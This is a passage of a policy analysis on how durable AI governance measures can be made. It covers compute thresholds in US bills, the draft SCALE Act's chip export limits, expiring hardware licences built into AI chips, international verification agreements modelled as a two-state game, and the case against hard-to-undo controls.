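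The official would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. These usually justify lowering a compute threshold, but the official could respond only by leaving it unchanged. A power only to raise thresholds still lets officials adjust for inflation, and small regular increases might reduce the pressure for a sudden large one. Congress never adjusted the $50 billion bank threshold for inflation before raising it fivefold.

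Representative John Moolenaar, a Republican, took another approach to chip exports in an April 2026 discussion draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026) would set the limit like this:

1. The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence assess the AI chips that China makes itself.
2. They count a chip only if its makers produce enough to meet at least 25% of the demand from China and the other restricted countries.
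3. The Secretary sets a limit of no more than 110% of the best such chip's performance, and denies licences for anything faster.
4. The Secretary sets the limit again at least once a year.

Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it would fall within the TPP limit only if China mass-produced a chip with a TPP of at least about 14,400 (15,832 ÷ 1.1 = 14,393). The H200 would also have to meet limits on memory and connection speed.

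The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. This is partly deliberate, because the draft is meant to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their own market. The Secretary could lower the limit from the previous year's level only by telling Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. But another clause would require officials to deny every application if no Chinese chip met the 25% test. The two clauses could conflict while Chinese chipmakers were replacing one model with the next and neither model was selling enough to meet the test.

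Under a second limit, officials would presume denial of any export that would bring the AI hardware available to the restricted countries above 5% of the American total. This limit would probably have blocked most of the approvals that BIS granted by May 2026, which covered 879,868 chips. For that many chips to stay within 5%, the United States would need about 17.6 million similar chips, even if China had none already. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

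Tying the limit to Chinese production makes it harder for companies to lobby for a convenient number, but they would lobby over the measurements instead. The draft tries to protect the measurements too. Two years after the first assessment, the Secretary could change how officials measure chips, but either of two congressional committees could block the change with a written objection. This committee veto would probably not survive a lawsuit, because the Supreme Court struck down a veto by one house of Congress in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill avoids this problem by using a joint resolution, which passes both houses and goes to the president.

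| Bill | Who can change the limit | Which way it can move | How it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Congress and the president | Up or down | Misses more dangerous models, covers more companies |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An under secretary | Up only | The same, unless the official raises it and releases some companies |
| SCALE Act, April draft | The Commerce Secretary | Up with Chinese chips, down only with a written security finding | Looser as China catches up |

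Regulators can also have the power to raise or lower a threshold, as governments do under the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using broad capability tests to decide when to move it. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a quarter of the compute, officials could lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. This would keep the rule at the same level of capability. But in the earlier example of 32 developers, the change would immediately raise the number covered from one to four, and the three new ones would have good reason to oppose it.

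These clauses don't help if officials stop enforcing the rule. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general who opted in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A federal administration could not then have ended enforcement alone. In return, that version would have barred states from adding similar duties.

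### Licences that expire inside the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building part of the enforcement into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can check what the chip is doing and block it. One use is a time-limited operating licence:

1. A government agency creates a digital licence for the chip, valid for perhaps three months, and signs it with a secret key.
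2. The chip's owner loads the licence. It can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The guarantee processor uses a matching public key to confirm the signature, and a secure clock to check the date.
4. When the licence runs out, the processor stops the chip or restricts it to a few permitted tasks until the owner loads a new licence.

Once a chip has shipped under an ordinary export licence, the government loses most of its control, and the buyer keeps access if the agency does nothing. An expiring licence reverses that default by ending access unless the agency renews it. Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because its owner could block a shutdown signal.

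Licences that expire unless the government renews them keep restrictions in force even if officials neglect them. But a long government shutdown, like the one that slowed BIS in 2025, could delay renewals and switch off lawful data centres. Longer licences reduce this risk but give the government less control. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so an owner that had just renewed a three-month licence could finish a training run about three times the size of the European threshold after the government had decided to stop it. With a one-week licence, the owner could perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

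### How much of the hardware exists

The chip would need a processor that can check signatures, a clock its owner can't reset, protection against reinstalling old software, and an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody opens it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found that many of these parts existed separately. Nvidia's chips already contain small control processors, and Nvidia could probably add a simple licence check to existing chips through an update. But somebody with physical access might defeat the check by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a signature.

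The tamper-resistant enclosure is harder to build. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices on sale in April 2025 had the highest American rating for tamper resistance. Engineers would have to adapt this kind of protection to AI chips, which give off far more heat than those devices. The prototype Petrie and Aarne mention is far from the full design. It measures a chip's power use, which can help identify what the chip is doing.

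By one estimate, adding the hardware lock to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. A president who took office in January 2029 could cancel the programme before it had much effect, so the lock would need lasting political support. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure.

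Other researchers doubt that the chip is the right place to enforce restrictions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have flaws that nobody can repair, and considers separate verification hardware instead. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, so that defeating just one wouldn't unlock it. That could help with future chips, but not with the millions that companies already own.

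Location checks are much closer to use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one method, in which a trusted computer sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. At the end of November the company said it would require some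 foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. Officials can use tracking to learn that a chip has moved, but they still have to decide how to respond.

### Why the issuer can still be pressed

An expiring licence doesn't remove the revocation problem, because an agency that lets an important developer's licence lapse will be blamed just as if it had revoked a permanent one. Officials would probably renew most licences routinely, and a developer could lobby for longer ones. A president could also offer renewals in trade talks, as the Trump administration did with H20 licences. In the toy model of repeal costs, expiry makes access easier to end but doesn't reduce the harm of ending it.

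Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback mode in which a chip without a valid licence could still run small jobs and approved models. They compare this to a bill of rights for users. If hospitals could keep using their existing models, an agency could more believably threaten to refuse a developer permission for a new training run. But the fallback rules would have to be permanent to reassure users, so officials couldn't reliably fix mistakes in them.

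The government could also share its signing power, so that each licence needs approval from several agencies or countries. A company would then have to persuade all of them. But one signatory could hold up everyone's licences to win a concession on something else.

### Limits that depend on another country's limits

A government may keep a condition because a rival keeps a matching one. If two countries agree to limit training and let each other verify compliance, a government that loosens its own limit risks the other doing the same. A company asking for a waiver then has to convince its government that the waiver is worth that risk. Mutual verification also guards against lax enforcement, since foreign inspectors have strong reason to look for violations that domestic officials would rather ignore. The agreement offers no protection if both governments want to loosen their limits.

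*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two states to ask when such an agreement would hold. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race be worth W. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, a state has no reason to break it as long as:

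W × (1 − p) × q < 1

If W is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement holds while q is below 74%. Fast detection keeps q near 50%, because the other side can respond almost immediately.

A new government can decide to leave the agreement even if the technology stays the same. Suppose q is 55%. A leader who accepts the figures above (1.5 for winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe) expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.74 from breaking the agreement, and so keeps it. If the next leader values winning at 2 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, the expected value rises to 2 × 0.95 × 0.55 = 1.05, and the state leaves.

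The paper also claims that if p is greater than 1 ÷ W, a state should keep the agreement however likely it is to win. But its own formula gives a cutoff of 1 − 1 ÷ W. The two cutoffs are equal when W is 2, but for a state that values winning at 10, the top of the range the paper discusses, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 90%, not 10%. An agreement with a very ambitious state is therefore much less secure than the paper's claim implies.

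Once one state withdraws, the other has little reason to keep a limit that restricts only itself. Both still have all their chips and can immediately put them to the forbidden use. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium collapsed in a similar way. Suspicion could also end an agreement without a proven violation, for instance if one state said it had lost a shipment of chips and the other didn't believe it.

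Chips could instead enforce the agreed limit themselves, with a lock that accepts new rules only when every major government signs them. A state could then leave the agreement only gradually, by making chips without the lock. But a state that secretly found a way around the lock could keep its rivals bound by refusing to sign the update that would release them. The paper therefore considers verification without automatic enforcement probably more stable. That seems right while the hardware is immature, because nobody could be confident that every flaw had been found.

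The signatures also cause difficulties. The paper suggests that each set of rules should expire after perhaps three months, so that everyone has to install the latest version. If governments couldn't agree on new rules before the old ones expired, all the chips would stop. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent this, but with three governments, any two could refuse and make demands of the third. If one government could extend the rules alone, it could secretly keep using weaker rules in some of its data centres.

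### The case against making conditions hard to undo

A durable rule can keep a bad measurement in use. The 1997 act on computer exports did this with MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and a compute threshold that only Congress can change could do the same. Companies would keep paying to comply, and the public might think it was better protected than it was.

Durable controls also give power to governments that the controls' designers may not trust. An agency that can refuse to renew a licence could switch off the computers of a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that had angered the president. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling compute has "significant potential for abuse". The Center for American Progress raised a similar worry about the secret release standards of 2026. A later president could quickly drop those standards, but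 a licence check built into every new chip would be much harder to remove.

The objection about voters is strongest for hardware and treaties. A later majority can repeal an ordinary statute, even if doing so is difficult. But if chips follow only rules that several governments have signed, voters could replace every member of Congress and existing chips would still enforce the old rules. Voters would have to wait for new chips or persuade foreign governments to sign new rules.

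Supporters of durable limits can reply that permitting development sometimes binds later voters too, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. A government that lifts a limit late, by contrast, loses only the benefits it missed in the meantime. Those benefits could be large, since delay might hold back new medicines as well as new weapons. The reply is persuasive for models that could do irreversible harm, but it doesn't justify locking in limits on ordinary ones.

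A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, partly addresses worries about outdated rules and binding later voters. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, developers would be free of the condition, which is the opposite of what happens when a chip licence expires. Companies would only need to delay the renewal, which is usually easier than winning a vote for repeal.

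The July FRONTIER Act puts time limits on individual orders instead of on the power to issue them. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict it for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Secretary could keep renewing a final order, but each renewal would require a new finding. Because the power would have no expiry date, opponents couldn't end it by letting it lapse.

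The developer could also ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to prove the case, and then go to a federal court in Washington. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the controls of June 2026, unless officials gave a different reason for them. But judicial review protects developers from too much restriction more reliably than it protects the public from too little, because a developer can challenge an order, while American courts usually decline to review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

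Designers can also use the hardware to limit abuse by governments, but this similarly makes the restrictions harder to enforce. A system that only verifies what chips have done gives governments no new power to switch them off, but it also can't stop a violation. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough, no single government could disable a company's chips. However, a developer that one government had turned down would apply to the most lenient of the others.
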